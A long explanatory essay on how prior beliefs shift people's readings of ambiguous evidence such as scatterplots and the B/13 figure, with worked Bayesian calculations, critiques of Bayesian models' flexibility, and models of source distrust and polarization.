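# How prior beliefs bias the reading of ambiguous statistical evidence, and how well Bayesian models explain it

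## What it means for a belief to bias the reading of evidence

People who already think two things are connected tend to report a stronger connection when they look at data about them. Psychologists have found this with graphs, tables and summaries of studies, and they usually call it a bias. But Bayesian models treat reasoning as combining earlier beliefs with new evidence according to the rules of probability, and a reasoner who follows those rules should rely on earlier beliefs when the evidence is unclear. So a person whose reading of the data shifts with their beliefs may be making a mistake or may be reasoning correctly.

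A belief effect is a difference in how people read the same evidence that depends on their prior beliefs, whether or not anyone has made a mistake. For example, a scatterplot, a graph in which each dot gives two measurements of one case, might show a loose cloud of dots rising from left to right. If the axes are labelled as the number of environmental regulations in a region and the quality of its air, most readers expect the two to go together. If the same dots are labelled as the number of lawyers and the annual rainfall, many readers will estimate a lower correlation (here a number between 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one), even though the correlation hasn't changed. These labels come from *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (Xiong, Stokes and colleagues, 2022), which found that estimates for such plots moved towards people's beliefs by about 0.1 in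 either direction, compared with estimates for the same dots labelled "X" and "Y".

### Bayes' rule

A prior is what a person believes about a quantity or claim before seeing a piece of evidence, including how sure they are. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be if a claim were true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood if the claim is true divided by the likelihood if it is false, and it measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of ten means the evidence is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and a ratio of one means the evidence has no bearing on the claim. The posterior is the belief that results from combining the prior with the evidence.

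For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

The same equation holds for not-H, with the same denominator. Dividing one equation by the other removes the denominator and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

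Wu, Xu and colleagues give an example in *Towards a Bayesian Model of Data Visualization Cognition*. Some companies are "strong", with a 60% chance that sales rise from one month to the next, and the rest are "weak", with a 40% chance. Each month is independent of the others. A tea seller's sales over six months are 10, 21, 29, 19, 35 and 42, which makes four rises and one fall. A strong company produces that sequence with probability 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 0.052, and a weak one with probability 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or about 0.015, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.4. A reader who thinks that half of all companies are strong starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. A reader who thinks that only one company in ten is strong starts at 1 to 9 and ends at 3.4 to 9, a probability of 27%. Both readers gave the chart the same weight, so they disagree afterwards only because they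 started with different beliefs.

Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who reports a coyote outside her house. The author believes her, but if she reported a polar bear, he would assume that she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. This looks like confirmation bias, the habit of accepting what fits one's views and rejecting what does not, and the essay argues that such bias is hard to separate from normal reasoning. The essay also describes the listener as discounting the evidence, but the odds form of Bayes' theorem allows a more careful description. Suppose that the friend is 100 times as likely to report an animal when it is there as when it is not. Her report then raises the odds of a coyote from 1 to 10 to 10 to 1, and the odds of a polar bear from 1 to a million to 1 to 10,000. The listener gives her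 word the same weight in both cases. Giving an unwelcome report a lower likelihood ratio is a further step that needs its own justification.

### Noisy evidence and evidence with two readings

The tea example has clean likelihoods, but much real evidence is ambiguous, and it can be ambiguous in two ways. It can be noisy, meaning that there is a definite quantity to read but the reader can estimate it only imprecisely, as with the correlation in a cloud of dots. It can also be open to more than one reading. The standard example is a figure that people can take for either the letter "B" or the number "13", which *Visual imagination can influence visual perception* (Mozhdehfarahbakhsh, Hecker and colleagues, 2024) credits to the psychologists Bruner and Minturn. Macmillan's textbook illustration *A Context Effect on Perception* puts the same shape in a row of letters, where people read it as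 B, and in a row of numbers, where they read it as 13.

A review of vision research, *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, reports that expectations alter appearance most when the input is ambiguous or has several competing interpretations. A prior shifts a noisy reading by some amount, so that a reader says 0.55 where they would have said 0.5. With the B/13 figure, it leads the viewer to one reading or the other. A longer look or a second measurement reduces noise, but only context can settle how to read the B/13 figure, because the viewer can already see every stroke. A lot of evidence is both noisy and ambiguous. A study of forty patients gives a noisy estimate of a treatment's effect, and if the patients chose their own treatment, the result also has more than one explanation.

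Decision theorists use "ambiguity" differently, to describe a choice in which the person does not know the probabilities, such as a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. A reader of a noisy graph may know all the relevant probabilities and still not know the answer.

### The sample question and the world question

Many studies do not distinguish between asking what a sample shows and asking what is true in the world. In the tea example, the number of monthly rises is a fact about the sample, and the answer is four whatever the reader believes about companies in general. Whether the company is strong is a question about the world, and it would be an error to answer it without using the prior.

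Wu and colleagues asked the world question: how probable it was that the company was strong. Xiong and colleagues asked the sample question: how strong the correlation was in the graph on the screen. Someone who sees and reports a clear correlation between lawyers and rainfall, but still believes that lawyers have nothing to do with rain, has answered both questions well.

A prior can legitimately affect the answer to the sample question only by making up for an imprecise reading of the graph. Hardly anyone can compute a correlation by eye. When Xiong and colleagues labelled the axes only "X" and "Y", the average estimates were close to the true values of 0.4 and 0.6, but individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.2. A reader that uncertain can use meaningful axis labels as a hint, because in ordinary life samples of strongly related variables usually show strong correlations.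 The hint should count for more when the reading is less precise relative to the prior, and for nothing if the exact coefficient is printed under the graph.

This complicates the scatterplot case. The researchers generated the dots at random to fit preset correlations and swapped the labels between the stronger and weaker plots, so within the experiment the labels carried no information about the dots. A participant who knew this should have ignored the labels, but one who thought the graphs showed real data had some reason to use them. A participant who took "how strong is this relationship?" as a question about guns and crime in general, rather than about the plot, would apply their whole prior, and the experimenter would score the answer as a misreading.

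### Average error and departure from Bayes' rule

"Bias" also has two meanings here. In statistics it means an average error in a known direction, as when a bathroom scale reads a kilogram heavy. Xiong and colleagues measured bias in roughly this sense, as a shift towards what the viewer believed. Wu and colleagues use the word for the gap between a person's answer and the posterior that Bayes' rule yields from the prior and the data.

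A reader who always follows Bayes' rule can still have an average error. Suppose the reader knows that 80% of graphs with a certain label have a correlation of 0.6 and the other 20% have a correlation of 0.4. A quick look identifies the kind of graph correctly only three times in four. The reader reports the average of the two correlations, weighted by their posterior probabilities. When a graph looks weak, the odds that its correlation is 0.6 are 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, and the reader reports 0.51. When it looks strong, the odds are 4 × 3, or 12 to 1, and the reader reports 0.58.

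If this reader sees many graphs whose true correlation is 0.4, three-quarters will look weak and a quarter will look strong, so the average report will be 0.53. This is 0.13 too high, in the direction of the reader's belief, and seeing more graphs of the same kind will not remove the error. For graphs with a true correlation of 0.6, the average report is 0.57, which is slightly too low. Over the full mix of graphs, these errors cancel, and the average report equals the average true correlation, 0.56. A reader who ignored the label and trusted every glance would do worse, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the Bayesian.

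The errors cancel only if the prior is accurate. If the two kinds of graph are in fact equally common, the same reader still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the large overestimates for the 0.4 graphs outweigh the small underestimates for the 0.6 graphs, and the average report across all the graphs is about 0.05 too high. This error comes from the prior, and whether the reader is to blame for it depends on where the prior came from.

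An experimenter who finds that people's reports lean towards their prior beliefs has therefore found an average error, but not necessarily irrationality. A lean of 0.1 could be too large, too small or exactly what Bayes' rule requires. To tell which, the experimenter needs to know how strong the prior was and how imprecisely people read the evidence.

### From looking to reporting

Bayes' rule also leaves open whether a belief affects where people look, what they see, what they remember or what they report. Xiong and colleagues claim only an effect on reports, and they offer two explanations for it. Viewers may give more weight to the dots that fit their belief, or they may have a range of plausible values in mind and report one from the end that their belief favours.

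An experiment with a figure that can be read as B or 13 shows how hard these stages are to separate. In *See What You Want to See*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) told students that a computer would show either a letter or a number, and that this would decide whether they drank fresh orange juice or a green, foul-smelling "veggie smoothie". The screen flashed the ambiguous figure for 400 milliseconds and then appeared to crash, and the experimenter asked whether anything had come up. Of the 50 students in the analysis who named a character, 82% named the one that earned them the juice. To check whether students were simply lying, Balcetis and Dunning showed 28 others a clear B or a clear 13. All of them reported it correctly, even when that meant drinking the smoothie.

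Xiong and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of people seeing what they expected, but it varied what people wanted. The difference matters because Bayes' rule accounts for expectations but not wishes. Neighbouring letters or numbers are closer to a prior. *Context‐Sensitive Conscious Interpretation and Layer‐5 Pyramidal Neurons in Multistable Perception* describes an experiment in which the neighbours still biased whether viewers read a figure as "B" or "13", though more weakly, when masking kept viewers from being aware of them. Effects like this do not always appear. Mozhdehfarahbakhsh and colleagues showed 21 people a clear "S" or "8" for five seconds and then a figure that could be either. Some individuals favoured the character they had just seen and others favoured the alternative, but the group as a whole favoured neither.

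The earliest thing the juice could have affected is where students looked. A student who hopes for a number might attend to the gap between the "1" and the "3". Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, object that the B/13 experiment did not measure attention. They compare shifting attention to turning off the lights, which changes the input to vision but not how vision works. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, followed this up with several ambiguous figures, including B/13, and found biased perception only when people were free to choose where to look.

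Memory may also have played a part, since the students answered after the figure had disappeared. Firestone and Scholl describe an older case in which children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged from memory, not while they were looking.

The bias could still lie in what students reported rather than in what they saw. A student who was honestly unsure what had flashed up could have reported the figure that earned the juice. The test with clear figures cannot rule this out, because nobody is unsure about a clear B. Balcetis and Dunning tried to address this with a horse/seal figure and a hidden camera. When a farm animal would bring the better drink, 63% of participants looked first to the on-screen label "farm animal", against 31% when a sea creature would. This makes deliberate misreporting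 less likely, though it does not show where on the figure people had been looking.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, tested whether a prior changes what people see or only what they report. Participants saw a line and then either classed it as short or long, or reproduced its length. They learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared. When long lines were more common, people chose "long" more often, but their reproductions hardly changed. A visual illusion, by contrast, shifted both. However, *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes* fitted a model of choices and reaction times and concluded that expectation biased the gathering of sensory evidence rather than the later decision. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues fitted models of the same family to their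 own tasks and found that the model estimates alone cannot establish whether a bias is perceptual, so their reproduction task is the more direct test.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with lines and simple figures are the best tool for locating the stage at which a belief has its effect. The experimenter knows exactly what was on the screen, can set the prior by changing how often each item appears, and can measure the response in more than one way. But the beliefs tested, such as how long a line is, are not ones that people have held for years or argued about.

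People bring existing beliefs to a graph, but the experimenter still knows the correct answer to a question about the sample, so average error is easy to measure. Departure from Bayes' rule is harder to measure. Xiong and colleagues recorded beliefs as agreement, from 1 to 7, with a statement that two variables rise together. A rating of 6 does not translate into a prior over correlations, and without a prior there is no Bayesian answer to compare with the shift in people's answers.

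When people rate written studies, researchers often cannot measure even the average error, because there may be no correct rating of how convincing a study is. Researchers can still measure the belief effect by comparing people with opposed beliefs, but they cannot tell from this comparison which side has misjudged the study, or whether either has.

To detect a departure from Bayes' rule, experimenters have to fix or measure the prior and the likelihoods and then ask participants for the posterior, as Wu and colleagues did with their companies. This makes the task artificial, and participants may still not use the prior they are given. Wu and colleagues point out that a participant who is told that 50% of companies are strong may assume 40% after reading bad economic news. In records of real disputes, the beliefs are the participants' own and the stakes are real, but usually nobody has measured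 the priors, the two sides dispute the likelihoods, and the truth may still be unknown.

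## The basic Bayesian model of perception

Judging whether a reader leans too far towards a prior belief requires a quantitative model of how far they should lean. The usual model describes an observer who estimates a quantity by combining a prior with a noisy measurement. The idea goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, whose *Handbook of Physiological Optics* appeared in full in 1867 (Patton, *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*). Helmholtz held that perception involves unconscious inference, in which people use past experience to draw conclusions from incomplete sensory data without noticing.

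Probability entered the account much later. According to Seriès's *The 'Bayesian' approach to perception, cognition and disease*, theorists began to model the brain as inferring the causes of noisy inputs in the 1990s, and researchers began using the approach in laboratory studies of perception in the 2000s. It now has a textbook, Ma, Kording and Goldreich's *Bayesian models of perception and action* (2023). The core idea, stated in Stocker and Simoncelli's *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception* (2008), is that perception is a statistical estimation problem in which an observer infers some property of the world from uncertain sensory evidence.

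### A normal prior and a normal measurement

Call the unknown quantity θ. Before looking, the observer believes that θ is probably near some value μ₀, and a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² describes that belief. The observer then takes a measurement x, which scatters around the true θ with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

p(θ | x) ∝ exp[−(θ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀²] × exp[−(x − θ)² / 2σ²]

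The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Expanding the squares and keeping only the terms that contain θ leaves this exponent:

−½ (1/σ₀² + 1/σ²) θ² + (μ₀/σ₀² + x/σ²) θ

An exponent of this shape always belongs to a normal distribution. The first bracket is its precision, and the second bracket divided by the first is its mean. Multiplying through by σ₀²σ² then gives

estimate = μ₀ + (x − μ₀) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

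posterior variance = σ₀²σ² / (σ₀² + σ²)

The observer's estimate starts at the prior mean μ₀ and moves towards the measurement x by a fraction σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²) of the gap between them. If the prior is vague (large σ₀²), the fraction is close to one and the estimate almost equals the measurement. If the measurement is very noisy (large σ²), the fraction is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the prior mean.

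*Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) applies the same equations to a voter judging a politician's honesty. A thorough, credible investigation has a small variance and may settle the question, while a count of rumours has a large variance and should shift the voter's belief only a little.

The posterior variance is smaller than both the prior variance and the measurement variance, because precisions add. It doesn't depend on the measurement x, so an observer is as sure after a surprising measurement as after an expected one. People may instead doubt the source of a surprising measurement, and models that let the source be unreliable allow for that.

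Bayes' rule yields a posterior distribution, so to choose a single answer the observer also needs a loss function, which specifies how bad errors of different sizes are. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best answer is the mean of the posterior. In the basic model the posterior is normal, so its mean, median and peak are the same and the choice of loss function rarely matters. It matters more when priors have other shapes.

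### A worked example: estimating a correlation

Suppose a reader wants to know how strongly two things are related in a population, and has a sample in which the correlation r is 0.5. Correlations can't exceed 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that largely removes the problem:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On this scale, sample values are close to normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs of scores (Saylor Academy, *Sampling Distribution of r*). The sampling variance is therefore 1/(n − 3).

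The reader's prior is centred on r = 0.7, which is 0.867 on the z scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in z. This is a loose belief, equivalent to being 95% sure that the correlation lies between 0.08 and 0.93. The sample's correlation of 0.5 is 0.549 in z.

With 10 points, the sampling variance is 1/7, or 0.143, and the prior variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The reader accepts 0.16/0.303, or 0.528, of the gap:

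0.867 + (0.549 − 0.867) × 0.528 = 0.699

This converts back to a correlation of about 0.60. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples and adds a second reader, who is just as unsure but expects no correlation.

| Points in the sample | Share of the gap accepted | Estimate, prior centred on 0.7 | Estimate, prior centred on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
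| 103 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Both readers see the same sample and follow Bayes' rule. Their estimates still differ by about a third of a unit with 10 data points, but nearly agree with 103.

The prior has a precision of 1/0.16, or 6.25, and a sample of n points has a precision of n − 3, so this prior carries as much information as a sample of about nine points. A sample of ten points therefore counts slightly more than the prior, and a sample of a hundred counts far more. If the reader's prior had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would carry as much information as 103 points, and the reader would still estimate 0.61 after seeing a sample of that size.

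### When the question is only what the plot shows

The example was about the world question. For the sample question, perceptual noise, the imprecision of reading a correlation by eye, replaces sampling error. The standard deviation for Xiong and colleagues' "X" and "Y" plots was about 0.2, which near r = 0.5 is about 0.27 in z, a variance of 0.071. This variance only roughly approximates the noise in one person's glance because it also includes differences between people.

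The prior also changes. Because a sample can differ from its population, the reader is less certain about the sample than about the population, and the prior variance for the sample is 0.16 + 1/(n − 3). For a plot with 103 points, this is 0.17. A reader who perceives 0.5 at a glance moves 0.17/(0.17 + 0.071), or about 0.71, of the way from the prior mean to the perceived value and reports 0.57. If the coefficient is printed, perceptual noise is zero and the formula gives 0.5.

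Someone who judges the population by eye faces both kinds of noise and should estimate 0.58 for the same plot, almost the same as for the sample. With only 10 points, the estimates should be 0.54 for the sample and 0.62 for the population. A small sample is weaker evidence about the population, so the prior counts for more in the population estimate. It counts for less when the reader judges the dots themselves, because a small sample can differ more from the population it came from. An experimenter could therefore vary the number of dots to find out which question participants are answering, provided that people read 10 dots about as precisely as 103, which would need checking with unlabelled plots.

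### Predictions

The pull of the prior is the distance from the measurement to the estimate, which equals (μ₀ − x) × σ² / (σ₀² + σ²). The model makes the following predictions.

1. The pull grows with noise in the measurement. A brief or blurred look should leave more room for belief than a long, clear one.
2. The pull grows with confidence in the prior. Two people who expect the same correlation should differ if one of them is surer of it.
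3. The pull grows in proportion to the gap between prior and data, and it always points towards the prior mean. A reader who expects 0.7 should overestimate a plot of 0.5 and underestimate a plot of 0.9.
4. The pull fades as independent data accumulate. After k equally noisy measurements, the prior's share of the estimate is σ² / (σ² + kσ₀²), which shrinks towards zero. Repeated looks that share the same error don't count as independent.
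5. Estimates vary less than raw measurements. If repeated measurements of one thing have a standard deviation of σ, the estimates have a standard deviation of σ × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²).
6. The order of independent items does not matter. Each item adds its precision, and its value times its precision, to running totals, and a sum is the same in any order.
7. A person's present belief equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after the next piece of evidence.

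The last of these is the martingale property, named after a kind of random process whose expected next value is its present value. It holds for Bayesian updating in general, not only for normal distributions. For a claim H and the possible pieces of evidence e, the proof takes two lines:

expected posterior = Σ P(e) × P(H | e)

= Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The property requires only that the average expected change in belief be zero. People often put it as "you cannot predict the direction in which you will change your mind", which is exactly right for the normal model, where moves up and down are equally likely, but not in general. For example, the reader from the tea example who thinks that one company in ten is strong gives sales a 42% chance of rising next month, which would raise the belief from 10% to 14.3%, and a 58% chance of falling, which would lower it to 6.9%. The reader will probably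 become slightly more doubtful, but the less likely move is larger, so the average change is still zero.

The average is also based on the reader's own expectations about the evidence. An outsider who knows that the company is strong can predict that the reader's belief in its strength will tend to rise. So if people's beliefs drift in a predictable direction, either they are departing from Bayes' rule or their prior was wrong about what the evidence would be.

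If two people have different prior means but are equally sure of them and regard the evidence as equally reliable, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by the same fraction whatever the measurement is. Gerber and Green distinguish Bayesian from biased learning by whether new information affects such people equally, even if they start from opposite sides. Belief polarization therefore cannot happen in this basic model, and explaining it requires a richer model or a departure from Bayes' rule.

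### Telling the model apart from its rivals

Finding that answers lean towards belief does little to support the model, because several non-Bayesian processes produce the same lean.

A habit of reporting can produce some of the same results as the Bayesian model. Suppose a person always mixes 80% of what they saw with 20% of what they believe. Their answers will shift further toward the belief when the gap between the two is larger, and will vary less than their raw readings, as the Bayesian model predicts. But the 20% stays fixed, whether the plot flashes up for a tenth of a second or has the coefficient printed underneath. Studies can therefore distinguish the two explanations by testing whether the pull toward the belief changes with the noise in the evidence and with the person's confidence in the belief.

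Xiong and colleagues suggested a subtler habit, in which people report a value from the favoured end of a plausible range. This does produce a pull that grows with noise, because noise widens the range. However, the pull should be about the same size whether the gap is large or small, and it shifts answers without making them less variable. The clearest test is a plot that shows a stronger relationship than the viewer expected. Someone who habitually picks the high end will overestimate the relationship, while a Bayesian will underestimate it.

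Anchoring is a tendency to start from some number and adjust too little away from it. With a fixed rate of adjustment, its equation has the same form as the Bayesian estimate, so a single set of answers under one level of noise can't separate the two, but three other tests can. First, anchoring doesn't require the starting number to carry any information, so a number that people know to be random should have an effect, whereas a Bayesian would ignore it. Second, a fixed rate doesn't change with the level of noise, whereas a Bayesian's adjustment does, although this test is weaker against versions of anchoring in which people adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Third, order matters with a fixed rate. After two items, someone who always moves halfway towards each new item gives half the weight to the last item, a quarter to the first and a quarter to the starting point, whereas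 a Bayesian whose prior is as precise as each item gives a third to each.

Selective attention differs most clearly from Bayesian perception over the long run. Gerber and Green model it by supposing that a partisan who looks at bad news of size x registers only αx, where α is less than one. They point out that the same equation covers people who misread bad news and people who avoid it. If the truth is 0, reports of +1 and −1 are equally common, and the partisan halves every +1, the average report they register is −0.25, and more reports only make them surer of it. Unlike a Bayesian's error, this one doesn't fade with independent data. If selective attention fully explains the bias, the bias should vanish when an experimenter controls where people look, whereas a Bayesian pull should survive as long as the reading stays noisy.

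As the polar bear example illustrated, calling a report unconvincing is not enough to show selective attention. Gerber and Green add that the Bayesian model does rule out a reader whose beliefs don't change at all in response to the report.

None of these tests shows whether the prior changes what people see or only what they report, because the equations are the same in both cases. Colombo and Seriès argue more generally, in *Bayes in the Brain. On Bayesian Modelling in Neuroscience*, that behaviour matching a Bayesian model doesn't show that the brain does Bayesian calculations, because other methods, such as look-up tables, can give the same estimates without representing probabilities. For now, they regard the models as tools for predicting behaviour.

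### Is the model too flexible to be wrong?

The predictions above take the prior and the noise as given. A researcher who can choose both after seeing the results can fit them much more easily. If people report 0.60 for a plot whose true value is 0.5, a prior centred on 0.7 with 45% of the weight explains it, and so does a prior centred on 0.9 with 16%. Asking about many different plots determines the weight and the centre, but the weight depends only on the ratio of prior spread to noise. A vague prior with a noisy reading therefore gives the same average answers as a firm prior with a precise reading. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) ran into this problem when fitting such models to behaviour, because the data determined the ratio but not the two quantities separately. The scatter of people's answers would help separate them if all of it came from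 perception, but some comes from the act of responding.

Allowing priors of any shape makes matters worse. When noise is small and the loss is squared error, Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, give the average error at each true value θ as

bias(θ) = (1/J) × (slope of the log prior at θ) + (slope of 1/J at θ)

Here J is the precision with which the senses register values near θ. The second term can push estimates away from the prior, an effect seen in some experiments with simple images. If J is known, one can solve the formula for the slope of the log prior given almost any smooth pattern of errors, then integrate that slope to get a prior that would have produced those errors. A good fit obtained this way is therefore no evidence that people hold that prior.

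Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that this happens in practice. Their leading example is the illusion that objects move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it in 2002 with a prior that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the view is poor, but they acknowledged having no direct evidence for that prior. Other researchers then found that at high speeds low contrast can make objects seem to move faster. Stocker and Simoncelli replied in 2006 that their version of the model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that the only support for the new prior was the data it was meant to explain.

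Modellers have the same freedom in choosing the loss function. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump early. One analysis concluded that jumping early is still optimal, because goalkeepers also want to avoid conceding a goal while standing still, which feels worse. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, the same researchers could have called that optimal too. More recently, *The myth of the Bayesian brain* also criticizes Bayesian models as too flexible, but accepts that they can be useful for summarizing behaviour and designing experiments.

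Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the objection confuses a framework with a model. No experiment can refute the general Bayesian approach, just as none can directly refute the idea that the mind works like a network of simple units. But a particular model with a stated prior, likelihood and loss function can fail, and they argue that rival kinds of model have at least as many adjustable parts, though these are less visible. Their reply fairly defends the approach against the charge of being unscientific, but results support a specific model only if its parts were fixed before the results came in. Bowers and Davis (2012) respond that researchers do in practice treat a successful fit as evidence that people are close to optimal.

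Researchers can answer the objection more directly by measuring parts of the model independently. In an experiment by Ernst and Banks that Colombo and Seriès analyse in detail, people judged which of two ridges was taller. The researchers measured how variable the judgements were with touch alone and with sight alone, at four levels of visual noise. They then used the formula for the posterior variance above, with the two senses in place of the prior and the measurement, to predict how variable judgements would be when people used both senses together. The results were very close to the prediction, which the researchers could not have adjusted to fit. Researchers can also estimate priors independently. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of everyday predictions that took its priors from the actual distributions of the quantities people were asked about.

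The best reply to the objection is a recent mathematical analysis by Hahn and colleagues, who asked when a researcher can recover the prior, the sensory precision and the loss function from behaviour alone, without assuming a particular shape for the prior. With one low level of noise, the researcher can recover the precision but generally can't separate the prior from the loss function. With several levels, the researcher can usually recover all three, even without knowing how much noise each condition adds, because different combinations imply different changes in bias as noise rises. In their simulations, using four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials did.

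They checked this on an existing experiment in which people reproduced the orientation of striped patterns shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the best and worst loss functions fitted almost equally well. With the same number of trials split between a short and a long duration, the data could clearly favour some loss functions over others. However, if noise grows in proportion to the size of the thing judged, as it roughly does for lengths of time, and the prior has a matching skewed shape, researchers cannot separate the prior from the loss function however many noise levels they test. They may be able to do so by changing the mix of items that people see.

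This answers the claim that Bayesian models are inherently unconstrained, but the method has two limitations. It assumes that people are Bayesian and finds the Bayesian model that fits best, so researchers still have to compare that model with explanations based on habits, anchoring and selective attention. It also needs thousands of answers about a single simple quantity, and people asked about gun laws and crime give only a handful of judgements.

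A simpler design would work for scatterplots. Researchers could measure perceptual noise with unlabelled plots, ask people beforehand what range of correlations they expect, and show the labelled plots both briefly and at length. The model predicts a report of about 0.57 for a 103-point plot whose true correlation is 0.5, using the earlier values of 0.4 for the prior standard deviation and 0.27 for perceptual noise in z. An average report of 0.51 or 0.65, measured precisely enough, would count against the model.

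## Models in which belief changes what the evidence means

In the basic model, two readers with different prior beliefs still agree on how strong the evidence is. In practice, people who doubt a study's conclusion often doubt its methods too. Bayesian models can allow for this by treating the quality of the evidence as another unknown. These models account for much, but not all, of what psychologists have called bias. Several other models drop part of Bayes' rule to explain the rest.

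### Doubt about the source

Suppose a source is either reliable, and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and right half the time. Readers think the two are equally likely. The source reports that a claim is false. The probability of that report is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3/7 for every reader.

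After the source reports "false", a reader who gave the claim a 90% chance of being true lowers that to 79% (odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 7). A reader who gave it 10% lowers that to about 5% (1 to 9 becomes 1 to 21). The report is also evidence about whether the source is reliable, which both readers initially gave a 50% chance. For the first reader, the probability of hearing "false" was 0.34, and the probability that the source was reliable and would say "false" was 0.09, so trust in the source falls to 26% (0.09/0.34). For the second reader, these probabilities are 0.66 and 0.41, so trust rises to 62%.

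If an experimenter asked the two readers to rate the report, the first would call it weak and the second would call it sound. This is biased assimilation, yet both readers have followed Bayes' rule exactly. In an everyday example from Gerber and Green, a supervisor has heard from a dozen colleagues that an employee does poor work, and then one more colleague says the employee is very capable. The supervisor had no earlier reason to think this last colleague was a worse judge than the others, but now has reason to suspect it.

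The difference in trust carries over to other topics. If the same source says that an unrelated claim is true, and both readers had given that claim a 50% chance, the first reader will raise it to a 61% chance and the second to 75%.

Both readers still moved in the same direction on the original claim, because this kind of doubt can weaken a report's effect but not reverse it. Suppose a second source, with the same even chance of being reliable, says the claim is true. Its likelihood ratio of 7/3 cancels the first source's 3/7, and both readers return to their starting beliefs of 90% and 10%. The first reader now thinks the agreeing source is 60% likely to be reliable and the disagreeing one only 21%, so biased assimilation can be strong without any polarization.

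Using those ratings a second time would be a mistake. If the first reader reweighs the two reports by the new levels of trust, the agreeing report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 and the disagreeing one about 0.71, which together would raise the reader's belief in the claim from 90% to 95%. But the ratings already depend on the reader's belief, so this counts it twice. Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran a well-known 1979 experiment on beliefs about the death penalty, made the same distinction. They accepted that people may judge a surprising study more harshly, and objected only when people used that judgement to strengthen the belief that led to it.

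Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, generalize the example. A source states how accurate it is, and the reader gives that statement a degree of trust, τ, and gives the rest to some alternative account of where the reports come from. The reader then applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of the two:

likelihood used = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood

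Noor and Yang show that mixed reports cannot strengthen opposed beliefs if people share the same alternative, as the two readers did with guessing. The alternative has to depend on what each person already believes. Suppose the believer suspects that half of all reports come from someone who always says "false", while the doubter suspects someone who always says "true". To the believer, a report of "true" must be honest, but a report of "false" may have come from the person who always says it. One report of each kind then moves the believer from 90% to 98% and the doubter from 10% to 2%.

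Gerber and Green had considered a similar explanation for polarization and thought it unlikely to account for laboratory results. People may disagree about which of two conflicting studies is more precise, but Gerber and Green expected such disagreements to average out across a group. Suspicion that depends on prior belief would not average out. Bayes' rule doesn't settle whether such suspicion is reasonable, which depends on why people on each side hold it.

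Incomplete trust also has a testable consequence. A fully trusting reader needs only the likelihood ratio, so it makes no difference whether a signal appears 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% when it is false, or 0.9% and 0.1%. A doubting reader should respond less to the rarer signal, because something else probably produced it. With 50% trust and an alternative that produces the signal half the time regardless of the truth, the effective ratio is 2.3 for the common signal and 1.02 for the rare one. In Noor and Yang's example, a text message from a sibling asking for money looks more like a scam if the sibling hardly ever texts. They cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people updated less, on average, when the signal was rarer and the ratio was the same. None of the non-Bayesian rules they compare with their own allows for this.

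Misplaced distrust of sources can also make beliefs drift. Suppose a reader meets many claims, is 90% sure of each, and is right about 90% of them. Every source is reliable, but the reader thinks half of them are guessing. Reports will agree with the reader more often than the reader expects, and the reader's average belief will rise to about 93%. Noor and Yang call this pattern confirmatory updating, and here it results only from the reader's wrong prior about the sources.

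### What polarization requires

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two Bayesians should change their beliefs in opposite directions. They used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. They assumed that the two people agree on the diagram and all its conditional probabilities, and may differ only in their priors for the quantities that no arrow points to.

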